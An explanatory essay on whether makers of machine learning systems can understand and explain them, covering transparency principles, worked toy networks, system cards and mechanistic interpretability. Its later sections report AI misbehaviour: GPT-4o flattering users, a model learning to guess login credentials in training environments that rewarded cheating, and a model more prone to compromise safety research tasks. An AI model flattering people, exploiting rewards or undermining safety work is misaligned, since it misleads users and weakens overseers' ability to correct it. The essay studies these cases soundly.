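# Whether the creators of machine learning systems can understand and explain how they work

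## What the two principles ask and how a trained system is made

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. Engineers collect examples, set up an adjustable mathematical structure, and run a procedure that adjusts it until its outputs fit the examples. Chatbots, image recognisers and many of the tools that banks and hospitals use are made this way. These systems often work very well, but because no person wrote the rules that turn their inputs into outputs, people disagree about how well even their makers understand how they work.

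The disagreement matters because people commonly expect two things of any technology. The *knowledge principle* is that a system's creators know how it works. The *explanation principle* is that they can explain this to others. "Creators" means the people and organisations that design, train and release a system, taken together, so no one person needs to have all the knowledge. Some people hold that the creators of machine learning systems already know what matters. Others think researchers can find out how trained systems work by taking them apart, or that engineers must build systems in a form people can follow from the start. Still others think full understanding is unattainable, or that nobody needs it.

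Creators must know how a system works to explain it truthfully, though without that knowledge they can still produce something that sounds like an explanation. Even with it, they may fail to get the explanation across or decline to try. *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020) lists trade secrets among the obstacles and adds that too much openness can defeat a system's purpose by helping people to game it. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt applies the term "black box" both to models whose insides an observer cannot access and to models that are open to view but too complex to interpret. The two look the same to a person whose loan application a bank has refused, but they need different remedies. A court can order a company to disclose what it knows, but this doesn't help if the company doesn't understand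 the model either.

### How policy texts word the demand

Transparency is the most common principle in AI ethics guidelines, according to a count across 84 of them that Larsson and Heintz cite. The people who draft these guidelines tend to ask for explanations and assume that the knowledge needed to give them exists.

*Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* is one of the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Under it, those who build and run AI systems should provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context, and consistent with the state of ...". People affected by an output should get, "where feasible and useful", a plain account of the data, factors, processes or logic that led to it, and enough information to challenge it. The OECD does not generally extend this to source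 code. It also concedes that requiring explainability can reduce accuracy, because engineers may have to limit the variables to a set that people can follow. The wording does not separately require creators to understand the system themselves, and "where feasible" allows for a creator who honestly does not.

The *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group presented on 8 April 2019, make transparency one of seven requirements. Under this requirement, creators should explain systems and their decisions in a way that suits the listener, and should tell people what the system can and cannot do. Under a separate requirement, accountability, the group asks for auditability, meaning that someone can assess the algorithms, data and design processes. Auditability is closer to the knowledge principle, but an auditor could review a complete record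 of the design and data without anyone knowing how the finished system reaches its outputs.

Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, come closest to asking for both. They compared six earlier sets of AI principles, 47 principles in all, with the four that medical ethicists use: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. All six sets contained a demand that the medical list lacked, under names such as "transparency", "accountability" and "intelligibility". They called this demand explicability and divided it into intelligibility, which answers "how does it work?", and accountability, which answers "who is responsible for the way it works?" In their view, the other four principles depend on explicability, because nobody can judge whether a system does good or harm, or sensibly hand a decision over to it, without some idea of how it would act.

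Of the two principles, intelligibility covers both knowledge and explanation, because someone has to know how the system works and someone else has to be able to follow the explanation. Accountability is different, because a company can pay for the harm its system did even if nobody there can say how the harm came about. Floridi and colleagues would not consider that enough, as they think that holding people to account takes some understanding of why the bad outcome arose. They also say that the workings of AI are often unintelligible "to all but (at best) the most expert observers", which means they allow that even the experts may not understand them.

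*Use the transparency principle*, a page of Microsoft training material, makes creators responsible for explaining how their systems work and "why they work that way". This is a reasonable request for a program that somebody wrote line by line, but it is much harder to meet for a trained network because of how engineers make one.

### How training makes a network

Most current systems are neural networks, which are made up of small calculations called *neurons*. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a separate number, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. Today that function usually leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's *activation*, a word also used for the full list of numbers that a layer of neurons produces on a given input. Each layer passes its activations to the next,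 and the last layer gives the output. The multipliers and constants, which determine what the network does, are its *weights*, or parameters. Some textbooks call only the multipliers "weights" and call the constants "biases".

People choose the network's architecture, meaning how many layers and neurons it has, how they connect, and which fixed function the neurons use. They also choose the data and the training objective, a formula that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. They do not choose the weights, which start as small random numbers. A program runs examples through the network, measures the error, and works out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process. Engineers call this gradient descent.

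Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) point out in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of their textbook on deep learning, that the training data specify only what the last layer should produce. They don't specify what the layers in between should compute, which is why engineers call them hidden layers. Before deep learning, specialists mostly designed these intermediate steps by hand, which took decades of work for each task. Now the designer only needs to find a suitable broad family of functions, and training picks out the particular one. This saves an enormous amount of work, but it also means that nobody had to work out the intermediate steps to build the system, so perhaps nobody knows them.

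Training often produces *features* in the hidden layers. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". A network can learn a feature that no engineer has thought of or named.

In ordinary software, by contrast, somebody wrote each line for a reason. If a payroll program deducts too much tax, a programmer can find the line responsible. But people don't always understand the software they write. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel describes climate models that scientists assemble from sub-models of air, ocean, ice and vegetation. To make the pieces run together, they add "kludges", local fixes with no theory behind them, and after enough of these the model may no longer follow the tidy algorithm it seems to. She also cites cosmologists who ran the same calculation through two standard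 software packages and found coding errors that their field had not known about. Still, somebody wrote every line of these programs for some purpose, even if only to make them run, whereas a trained weight has its value because that value helped to lower the error.

### A network small enough to follow by hand

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville give an example that fits on a few lines. There are two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1. The wanted output is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Logicians call this "exclusive or". A purely linear formula, one that only multiplies the inputs by fixed numbers and adds, cannot do the job: the best such formula gives 0.5 every time. Two hidden neurons are enough:

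h1 = max(0, x + y)

h2 = max(0, x + y − 1)

output = h1 − 2 × h2

The expression max(0, …) is the fixed function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The network has nine weights. Four multipliers on the inputs are all 1, the constants in the hidden neurons are 0 and −1, the multipliers on the way to the output are 1 and −2, and the output's own constant is 0. These are the results for all four inputs:

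| x | y | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The outputs are right in every row, and here we can also explain why. Neuron h1 counts how many inputs are on. Neuron h2 stays at zero unless both are on, so it represents the feature "both". The output is the count, except that 2 is subtracted when both inputs are on, leaving 0.

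The textbook provides the finished weights, but training could arrive at one of them as follows. If eight of the nine weights already have the values above and the multiplier on h2, w, is −1, the network outputs 1 when both inputs are on, where it should output 0, and is right on the other three examples. The average squared error over the four examples is (2 + w)²/4, or 0.25. The slope of that expression is (2 + w)/2, or 0.5. A positive slope means that lowering w will lower the error, so the program subtracts the slope from w and gets −1.5, which reduces the error to 0.0625. Another step brings w to −1.75 and the error to about 0.016, and further steps bring w closer to −2. (In real training all the weights change at once.) No one told the program that h2 stands for "both", or that it could get "exactly one" by counting and then correcting.

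Suppose a stranger receives only the nine weights. The stranger can see every number in the system and calculate any output, but to know what the system does, they must still get from the arithmetic to "count the inputs, then cancel the count if both are on". This is easy here because the weights are small whole numbers, but Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville warn that gradient descent would usually not find such a clean solution. It might instead produce input multipliers of 0.4 for h1 and 1.6 for h2, a constant of −1.6 in h2, and output multipliers of 2.5 and −1.25. That network gives the same output as the first on every possible input, but most people would have to work through the arithmetic on paper to see what it does.

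Other solutions work differently. In one, the first hidden neuron computes max(0, x − y), the second computes max(0, y − x), and the output is their sum. This network also gets all four rows right, but it measures the difference between the inputs instead of counting. For the input x = 0.5, y = 0.5, which was not among the examples, the counting network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0. Someone who checked only the four rows could not tell the networks apart. "It computes exactly one of the two" describes both networks on those rows, but it doesn't determine what either will output for other inputs.

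### Why tracing every step can leave the question open

When a system has only nine weights, a person who can see them can work out what they do in a minute. For a large network, patience may not be enough. The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys once suggested that a computation would become transparent if one could slow it down until a person could examine each step. Creel has two objections. Examining a long enough program would take longer than a person's lifetime. Even if it did not, the person might reach the end without understanding how the steps work together or how much each contributed to the result.

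Following a single path from one input to one output is easier, but she does not think it can replace understanding the whole. A system may have a few simple paths, such as one that leads straight to an error message, and be baffling everywhere else. One can follow every path in the small network because there are only four. A network with a hundred on/off inputs has about 10^30 possible input combinations, and only understanding the rule could cover them all.

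Creel grants that someone with the input and the weights could trace the response of every neuron in a neural network and so predict how it will classify an image. It would still be unclear why the network classifies correctly, how much each neuron contributed, and why another network would behave differently. The word "transparency" tends to obscure this. Larsson and Heintz trace the word's appeal to a common metaphor in which knowing is seeing, with the "black box" as the opposite. The metaphor fails for a trained network because a company can publish all the weights for everyone to see without anyone understanding the network any better.

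### Three kinds of transparency, and three things to explain

Creel divides transparency into three kinds. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, or general rules, by which the whole system turns inputs into outputs. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, including what the parts are, what each contributes and how they interact. *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with the actual hardware and data. She leaves aside secrecy and audiences who lack the training to follow, and considers only the obstacles to understanding that skilled creators and users face, so her three kinds in effect divide the knowledge principle into parts.

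In the small network, functional transparency is knowing that the system counts the inputs and corrects for "both". Structural transparency is knowing that h1 does the counting, that h2 detects "both", and that the multiplier of −2 makes the correction. Run transparency would include knowing whether the 1 that arrived as y was a proper reading or came from a faulty sensor, which nobody could learn from the weights. Creel's own examples of run problems come from astronomy and the courts. Cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the data. Courts use scores that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, often based partly on the number of past arrests. Where police arrest people of different races at different rates for the same conduct, the scores are skewed too. Someone who studied only the algorithm or the code would miss this, because the skew comes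 from how the data were produced.

She argues that a person can have any one of the three without the others. Humphreys, by contrast, expected that breaking a process down into steps would also yield its algorithm. Trained networks support her view, because their creators can list every layer and trace any calculation but, in her judgement, lack functional transparency of what training has produced.

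That last qualification is needed because a machine learning system involves at least two algorithms, as Creel notes: the one that guides the learning, which people wrote, and the one that results from it, which they did not. She uses "functional transparency" for both and advises her readers to subdivide it when they need to. So besides asking what kind of knowledge a creator has, one has to ask what the knowledge is about. A request to explain "how it works" may concern the training process, the trained model or a single output. Mittelstadt draws much the same lines when he separates how a system's makers designed and tested it, how the model functions, and how one particular output came about. (His vocabulary differs. He calls the question about design and testing one of "transparency" and the other two questions of "interpretability", so he and Creel could agree on every fact about a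 system and still disagree on whether to call it transparent.)

The small network shows how different the answers can be. An explanation of the training process would include four examples, a squared error and gradient descent, and would fit the counting network and the difference network equally well. An explanation of the trained model would identify which of the two it is. An explanation of a single output might be, "The answer was 0 because both inputs were on; if y had been off, it would have been 1." This is true and could be useful to a person with a stake in the answer, but it also applies to both networks.

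Mittelstadt accepts explanations of this modest kind. He writes that naming a single decisive input value can be enough to explain one output, without describing all the relations inside the model. But he thinks understanding a model's entire logic is currently practical only for fairly simple models, with few features and few interactions between them.

The policy texts cover all three but do not always distinguish them. The OECD's "factors" and "logic" behind a decision concern a single output. The audits of data and design that the European Commission's expert group wants concern the training process. The group's request that people learn a system's capabilities and limitations concerns the trained model, but only its behavior, and creators can meet much of it by testing. A company could answer the last two requests honestly and in detail, disclosing its data sources, training objective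 and test scores, and still be unable to explain the steps by which the trained model turns an input into an output.

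## The view that creators already know what matters

Joshua Kroll argued in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) that a company may know what people need in order to judge its system even if it can't explain the steps inside its trained model and so seems to fail the knowledge principle. He thinks engineers who say they "cannot" understand an algorithm are looking at it too mechanistically.

People build systems for a purpose, and somebody decides that a system is good enough to use. That person has reasons, if only informal ones, and Kroll counts those reasons as an understanding of what the system does. He calls talk of inscrutable systems a category error because it draws attention to the tool and away from the people who designed it and chose to use it.

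### Knowing a system by its purpose and its results

Kroll borrows a distinction from logic to describe two ways of understanding a system, neither of which requires following its calculations. In logic, one can define a set *intensionally*, by a rule ("the positive even numbers below ten"), or *extensionally*, by listing its members (2, 4, 6 and 8). Intensional understanding of a system is knowing what its designers wanted it to do, how they went about it, and why they chose this design over others. Extensional understanding comes from measuring the system's inputs, outputs and effects on the world.

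Suppose a lender's model learns that well-dressed applicants tend to have higher incomes and so repay more often. The correlation may be strong, but nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and applicants who hear about the rule can dress up. Kroll thinks reviewers should reject such a model before anyone uses it. To do so, they need to know that clothes affect the score, but not how the network represents clothes. They can find out whether clothes affect the score by reading the list of inputs, or by changing the clothes and seeing whether the score changes.

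His main example of measurement is COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use for bail decisions. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. Kroll uses knowledge of the design to explain the harm that this audit revealed. He says the gap follows mathematically from local arrest rates and the designers' requirement that a given score mean the same risk for everyone.

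Kroll wants software makers to work more like aircraft engineers, who begin with properties that must always hold. When a pilot moves a control, the matching surface on the wing or tail must respond, so the engineers fit several actuators in case one fails. They also write *assurance cases*, documents meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended. He would have software makers record who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. If a company releases a system without adequate grounds and people suffer for it, he would call that malpractice. Doctors can't foresee every outcome either, but the law still punishes those who fall below a standard of care.

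Kroll has less confidence in a right to an explanation of each output. Software can produce a plausible explanation for a wrong answer as well as a right one, and people tend to trust a machine's output. Even many individual explanations may also fail to reveal that a system treats one group worse than another.

He grants that learned systems are "difficult to understand at a mechanistic level", but calls this barrier illusory because creators can get past it with careful experiments, new data or a different design. His claim that creators always have some reason for releasing a system is nearly true by definition, since "users seemed to like it" is a reason. He also claims that they can always learn enough about the system by experiment. This claim is much stronger and needs more support, because whether it holds depends on what their tests can find.

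### Secrecy that complexity does not explain

Some of what outsiders don't know about a system has nothing to do with machine learning. In his June 2026 essay *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, Ignacio Cofone accepts that engineers often can't say exactly why a particular input led to a particular output. But he separates this technical complexity from two other sources of opacity. One is a literacy gap, where a trained statistician could understand the system but a patient or their lawyer cannot. The other is deliberate secrecy, which he considers the most consequential of the three.

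His example is nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. The news outlet STAT found that managers set staff a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predictions. A Senate investigation found that the insurer's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the tool was introduced. According to a lawsuit, about nine in ten appeals succeeded, but fewer than one in 500 patients appealed.

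These figures show that something needed checking, but not that nine in ten of all denials were wrong, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The company could have counted denials and reversals without knowing how the model worked, and the 1% target was an instruction to employees that took no technical knowledge to understand. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce policies, training materials and documents on its internal AI review board.

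Companies often reply that disclosure would help people game the system. Cofone answers that this is a danger only if people can easily change what the system measures without really improving. For example, someone who pays every bill on time for years to get a better credit score has become a better credit risk. He also argues that a company can disclose some information without publishing everything. It could give the public its denial and error rates, give regulators its validation studies, and let independent auditors read the code under a confidentiality agreement.

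Eryk Salvaggio's *The Black Box Myth* (2025) makes a similar complaint about chatbots. Salvaggio accepts the statement by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that developers do not understand how their models work inside, but he objects to using this gap to make everything about the models seem mysterious. He defines transparency as publishing the training data, the criteria for choosing it, the rules for altering a user's text on its way in or out, and the system prompt, the instructions a company places before each conversation. Salvaggio writes that when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok came out, its distinctive character came from one line in its system prompt, which told it to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. Anyone could have understood that line if the company had shown it to them.

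### What creators can publish, and what they do publish

Creators know, or could find in their own records, where their data came from, how they filtered it, what objective they trained for, what architecture they chose, how much computing power they used, how the model did on tests, and which faults they have seen. They differ widely in how much of this they share. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure items. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before, though part of that fall may come from new indicators and newly included companies.

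The companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use the models after release. Ignorance can't account for much of this. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy it had used for training in 2024 and did not do so in 2025. Another gap may be partly real ignorance. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used, which matters because a model that has already seen the answers will score too well. Even a company that tries to report this can get it wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the company had trained the model only on the public training puzzles of a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-1. Anthropic then corrected this: it had also used the public test puzzles. (The scores it reported came from a separate set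 that it had not trained on.)

For most models, the main public document is a *model card*. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) describes these cards, first proposed in 2018, as short texts on what a model is for and how to use it responsibly. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports on 100 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. More than 90% covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, and roughly 60% covered uses for which the model is unsuitable. Only about 20% included anything on interpretability, meaning how the model reaches its outputs. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) adds that cards for downloadable models often don't mention when developers trained the model partly on other models' outputs. A business that builds on such a model can't tell what the model may have inherited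 from the others.

*System cards* cover more than the model, on the theory that risk depends on the whole product, including its data and safeguards. The leading companies now publish very long ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, has more than 200 pages, mostly on tests of dangerous abilities, resistance to misuse, honesty and general skill. Anthropic describes the training data in less than a page, as a "proprietary mix" of web pages, public and private datasets, and text from other models. A few pages cover the model's internal activations, mostly from an early version and from conversations that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged.

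OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a similar balance. OpenAI reports a long series of safety tests but says little about the data except that they were diverse and that it filtered them. It does, however, keep a public log of changes. Within three weeks of publication, it corrected its scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly and added a warning that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

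In Kroll's terms, these cards contain a lot of extensional evidence but little about design. Sometimes they also contain what he most wants to see, the reason for a release decision, which outsiders can then dispute. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of a large increase in the model's capabilities, and would share it only with a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

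Outsiders have a harder time checking the test results. Researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula compared five Anthropic system cards with others from OpenAI and Google. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results, because these depend on internal tools, large computing budgets or settings that the public cannot use. The researchers also found unfavourable results under reassuring headlines. Anthropic's card included a finding by British government testers that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, but the Simula team thought the company had played it down. The team saw similar problems at OpenAI and Google. An assurance case is supposed to persuade sceptics, but sceptics who can't repeat the tests have to rely on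 the company's account of them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive acts. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

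OpenAI's initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explained only that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called this "relatively thin" but compared the longer account that followed to a good report on a service outage. That account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how OpenAI trains an update. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of *reward signals* rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals represent things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

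For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the thumbs data had probably made the flattery worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

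This explanation supports the view that creators know a lot. OpenAI could list what it had changed, say which change it suspected and describe how that change would produce flattery. But the explanation covers only the training process. OpenAI did not identify any features or connections inside the network that had changed, and it did not describe retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery went away.

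OpenAI also failed to foresee the problem. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and users liked it in a trial. None of the tests OpenAI ran before release measured sycophancy, although its own published rules for its models discouraged it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

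*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a less forgiving version. The reporters write that people who tried the update were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily, and that OpenAI gave such figures more weight than the testers' doubts. OpenAI had written that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. So even a detailed explanation from a creator may leave out what some of its employees knew.

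OpenAI's remedy, restoring an earlier version, was also crude. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version was sycophantic too, as the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had more or less admitted. OpenAI kept it because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company apparently had no quick way to remove only the flattery, and knowledge of the network's internal workings might have helped it do so.

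### Faults that nobody designed

Kroll writes that people consider the behaviours of any artefact while they design and build it. Critics can answer that the makers of large models often discover abilities and faults only after training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the GPT-4o update worried him because OpenAI had released a model whose goals plainly differed from those the company had intended.

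OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives better evidence of the same thing. It describes how the company's models began to mention goblins more often. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Months later, staff noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate per response nearly 80 times that of other responses. They then compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words, and found that the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to favour the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

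The habit had also spread to conversations where nobody had chosen that personality. OpenAI attributes this to training on the model's own earlier answers, which can carry a rewarded style into other settings. Staff found the cause after training of the next model, GPT-5.5, had begun, so they had to suppress its references to goblins with a written instruction. Salvaggio's rule of thumb, that what appears most often in the training data appears most often in the output, would not have predicted any of this. OpenAI's analysts had considered a general internet trend as an explanation but set it aside because the references were concentrated in one personality.

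Anthropic had a more serious surprise while training Mythos 5.1 to operate a computer through its screen. A few practice tasks opened on a login page but supplied no password, and the training rewarded guesses such as "admin123". Staff spotted this by reading records early in the training run. In a new test, the model tried to guess credentials every time, as did the other Claude models tested. Anthropic then audited all its computer-use environments and found that about half either rewarded cheating or left openings for it. The company had tested new environments beforehand, but with older models that were not capable enough to find some of the loopholes. It removed the faulty environments from future training runs, but the model it was about to release had already been trained on them.

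Defenders of Kroll's view can accept all of this. Kroll does not claim that creators have perfect foresight, and he says that a mistake alone is not malpractice. Accountability depends on whether the creators had good enough reasons to release the system, which one can judge without knowing how it works internally. The GPT-4o case supports his view. OpenAI had a written rule against flattery, and some of its testers were uneasy, but it had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had built one in 2022. These facts are enough to conclude that OpenAI should have waited, without examining the model's weights. OpenAI drew much the same conclusion and promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems block a launch.

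This works well for assigning blame after a fault is found, but less well for preventing the next one, because people can only test for faults they have thought of. Someone who tested the counting network and the difference network only on the four "exclusive or" inputs would have had good reason to release either.

Creators can more easily know what matters when a system has a narrow purpose. If a tool only predicts how long patients need care, people can say in advance what failure would look like and check for it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, who asked it about a very wide range of subjects. OpenAI said that it was only then fully recognising how many of them wanted deeply personal advice. Nobody could have written a complete list of requirements for all those uses. Kroll might say that releasing a system without such a list is malpractice, but he also admits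 that what counts as responsible enough behaviour is "almost entirely unexplored". A strict standard would rule out most general-purpose chatbots, while a lenient one would accept reasons for release as weak as those OpenAI had in April 2025.

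## The view that trained models can be taken apart and understood

Creators can only test for faults they have thought of, so some researchers want to examine the trained network itself. They accept that creators fail the knowledge principle today but think this can change. In their field, *mechanistic interpretability*, researchers use a network's weights and activations to work out what computation it performs.

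In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei calls the current ignorance "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". When a language model summarises a financial document, he writes, nobody can say precisely why it produced one word rather than another. He quotes his co-founder Chris Olah, an early leader of this research, who likes to say that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

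Amodei doubts that testing from outside will be enough. If a model had learned to deceive people, he argues, asking it questions would be a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wants the equivalent of an MRI scan that would show, before a model is released, whether it tends to lie or seek power and where its safeguards are weak. He would "bet strongly" on having one within five to ten years. Anthropic aims for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He considers the work urgent because he thinks extremely capable AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he finds it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant" of how it works.

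Amodei acknowledges a commercial interest in this, because Anthropic hopes to sell to industries that need to explain their decisions. But researchers at universities, nonprofits and rival companies also hold the view. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that people understand a network when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it better. This standard is fairly easy to meet in part, since a team that used its knowledge of a network to remove one unwanted behaviour would have some understanding of it, even if the team could predict little else.

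In their review, Sharkey and colleagues compare the work to reverse engineering an engine. Researchers break the network into simpler parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. If it fails, they try a different description or divide the network differently. Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers have often treated their proposals as findings without testing them properly.

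### Swapping activations to test a circuit

A *circuit* is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out one identifiable computation. To look for one, researchers choose a behaviour and collect prompts that produce it. They then change the activations of different parts and see whether the behaviour changes. Observing the activations isn't enough, because a part can be active whenever the behaviour occurs without contributing to it.

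The usual method is *activation patching*. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". Researchers run the model on both and record the activations. Then they run the France prompt again, but replace one part's activation with its value from the Italy run. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", that part carries information about which country is in the prompt. The method can't find parts that do the same thing in both runs, such as those that make the answer a city.

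We can try this on the small network that counts its inputs to compute "exclusive or". When both inputs are on, h1 is 2, h2 is 1, and the output is 0. If we overwrite h2 with 0, its value when only x is on, the output becomes 2. The network no longer corrects for both inputs being on, which supports the idea that h2 supplies that correction. But no on/off input normally produces an output of 2, because h1 is never 2 while h2 is 0. Sharkey and colleagues warn that interventions like this can push a model outside its normal conditions and cause behaviour it would not otherwise show.

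Researchers test a candidate circuit by checking whether it behaves like the whole network on the task, whether it includes unnecessary parts, and whether it leaves out parts that matter. Several early circuits did poorly on these checks. A circuit can also match the network well on average over a set of prompts but badly on individual ones. The record of successes makes the approach look somewhat better than it is, because researchers have tended to pick tasks that are simple to define and study.

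Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes two further difficulties with large models. Some have several independent clusters of components that do exactly the same thing. Models can also "self-repair", meaning that when researchers switch off one component, others take over its work. A component may therefore be doing the work in normal use even if switching it off changes nothing.

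### A network that adds by going round a circle

The best-known complete success is a network that learned modular addition, in which the count starts again after reaching a limit. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 7 is 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a version with 113 numbers, from 0 to 112. They trained a small network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing.

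The network was a *transformer*, the type behind today's chatbots. A transformer has *attention* layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each position. This one had a single attention layer and a single layer of 512 neurons. It soon got every training example right but failed on pairs it had not seen. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

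Nobody had told the network how to add. By studying its weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues found that it turned each number into an angle. For a number a, it computed the sine and cosine of wa, where w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how many times the 113 positions wrap around the circle. It then combined the angles for the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry:

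cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network gave every candidate answer c a score, in effect the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over a few values of w, and picked the candidate with the highest score. For the correct answer, each angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so every cosine is at its maximum of 1 and the total is the highest.

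The 12-hour clock makes the numbers easier to follow. With k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 becomes 240 degrees and 7 becomes 210 degrees. The cosines are −0.5 and −0.87, and the sines are −0.87 and −0.5. The identities give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 for the sum. That is an angle of 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The neighbouring answers score almost as well, though, so it helps to add a second cosine with k = 5, where each hour is 150 degrees:

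| Candidate answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The correct answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13. With 113 positions, any single value of k would give some wrong answer a score of 0.998. The trained network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

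The periodic patterns in the activations suggested this account, but the interventions are better evidence. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output raised the error sharply, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula built from sines and cosines at one frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activation, and replacing these neurons with their formulas had no effect on accuracy. Keeping only the parts of the neurons' activity needed for the two identities lowered the error by 77%. These reductions in error would be hard to explain if the proposed algorithm were wrong.

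Knowing the algorithm also let the researchers detect learning that the test scores didn't show. Between roughly passes 1,400 and 9,400, the scores on both training and unseen pairs barely changed. But when they measured how well the network did with only its five frequencies, they found that it was already building the circular method. The jump in scores on unseen pairs came later, as training removed what was left of the memorised answers.

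In Creel's terms, this gave the researchers functional transparency of a trained network and much of the structural kind too, so her verdict on neural networks doesn't hold for every one of them. But the network did a single task with a known right answer, and the analysis took a great deal of manual work. Nanda and colleagues also could not have predicted when the jump would come. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) later found that an image-generating model used the same trigonometric identities to add numbers shown as pictures. That makes it seem less likely that the finding is peculiar to one small network, although the task is still modular addition.

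### More features than neurons

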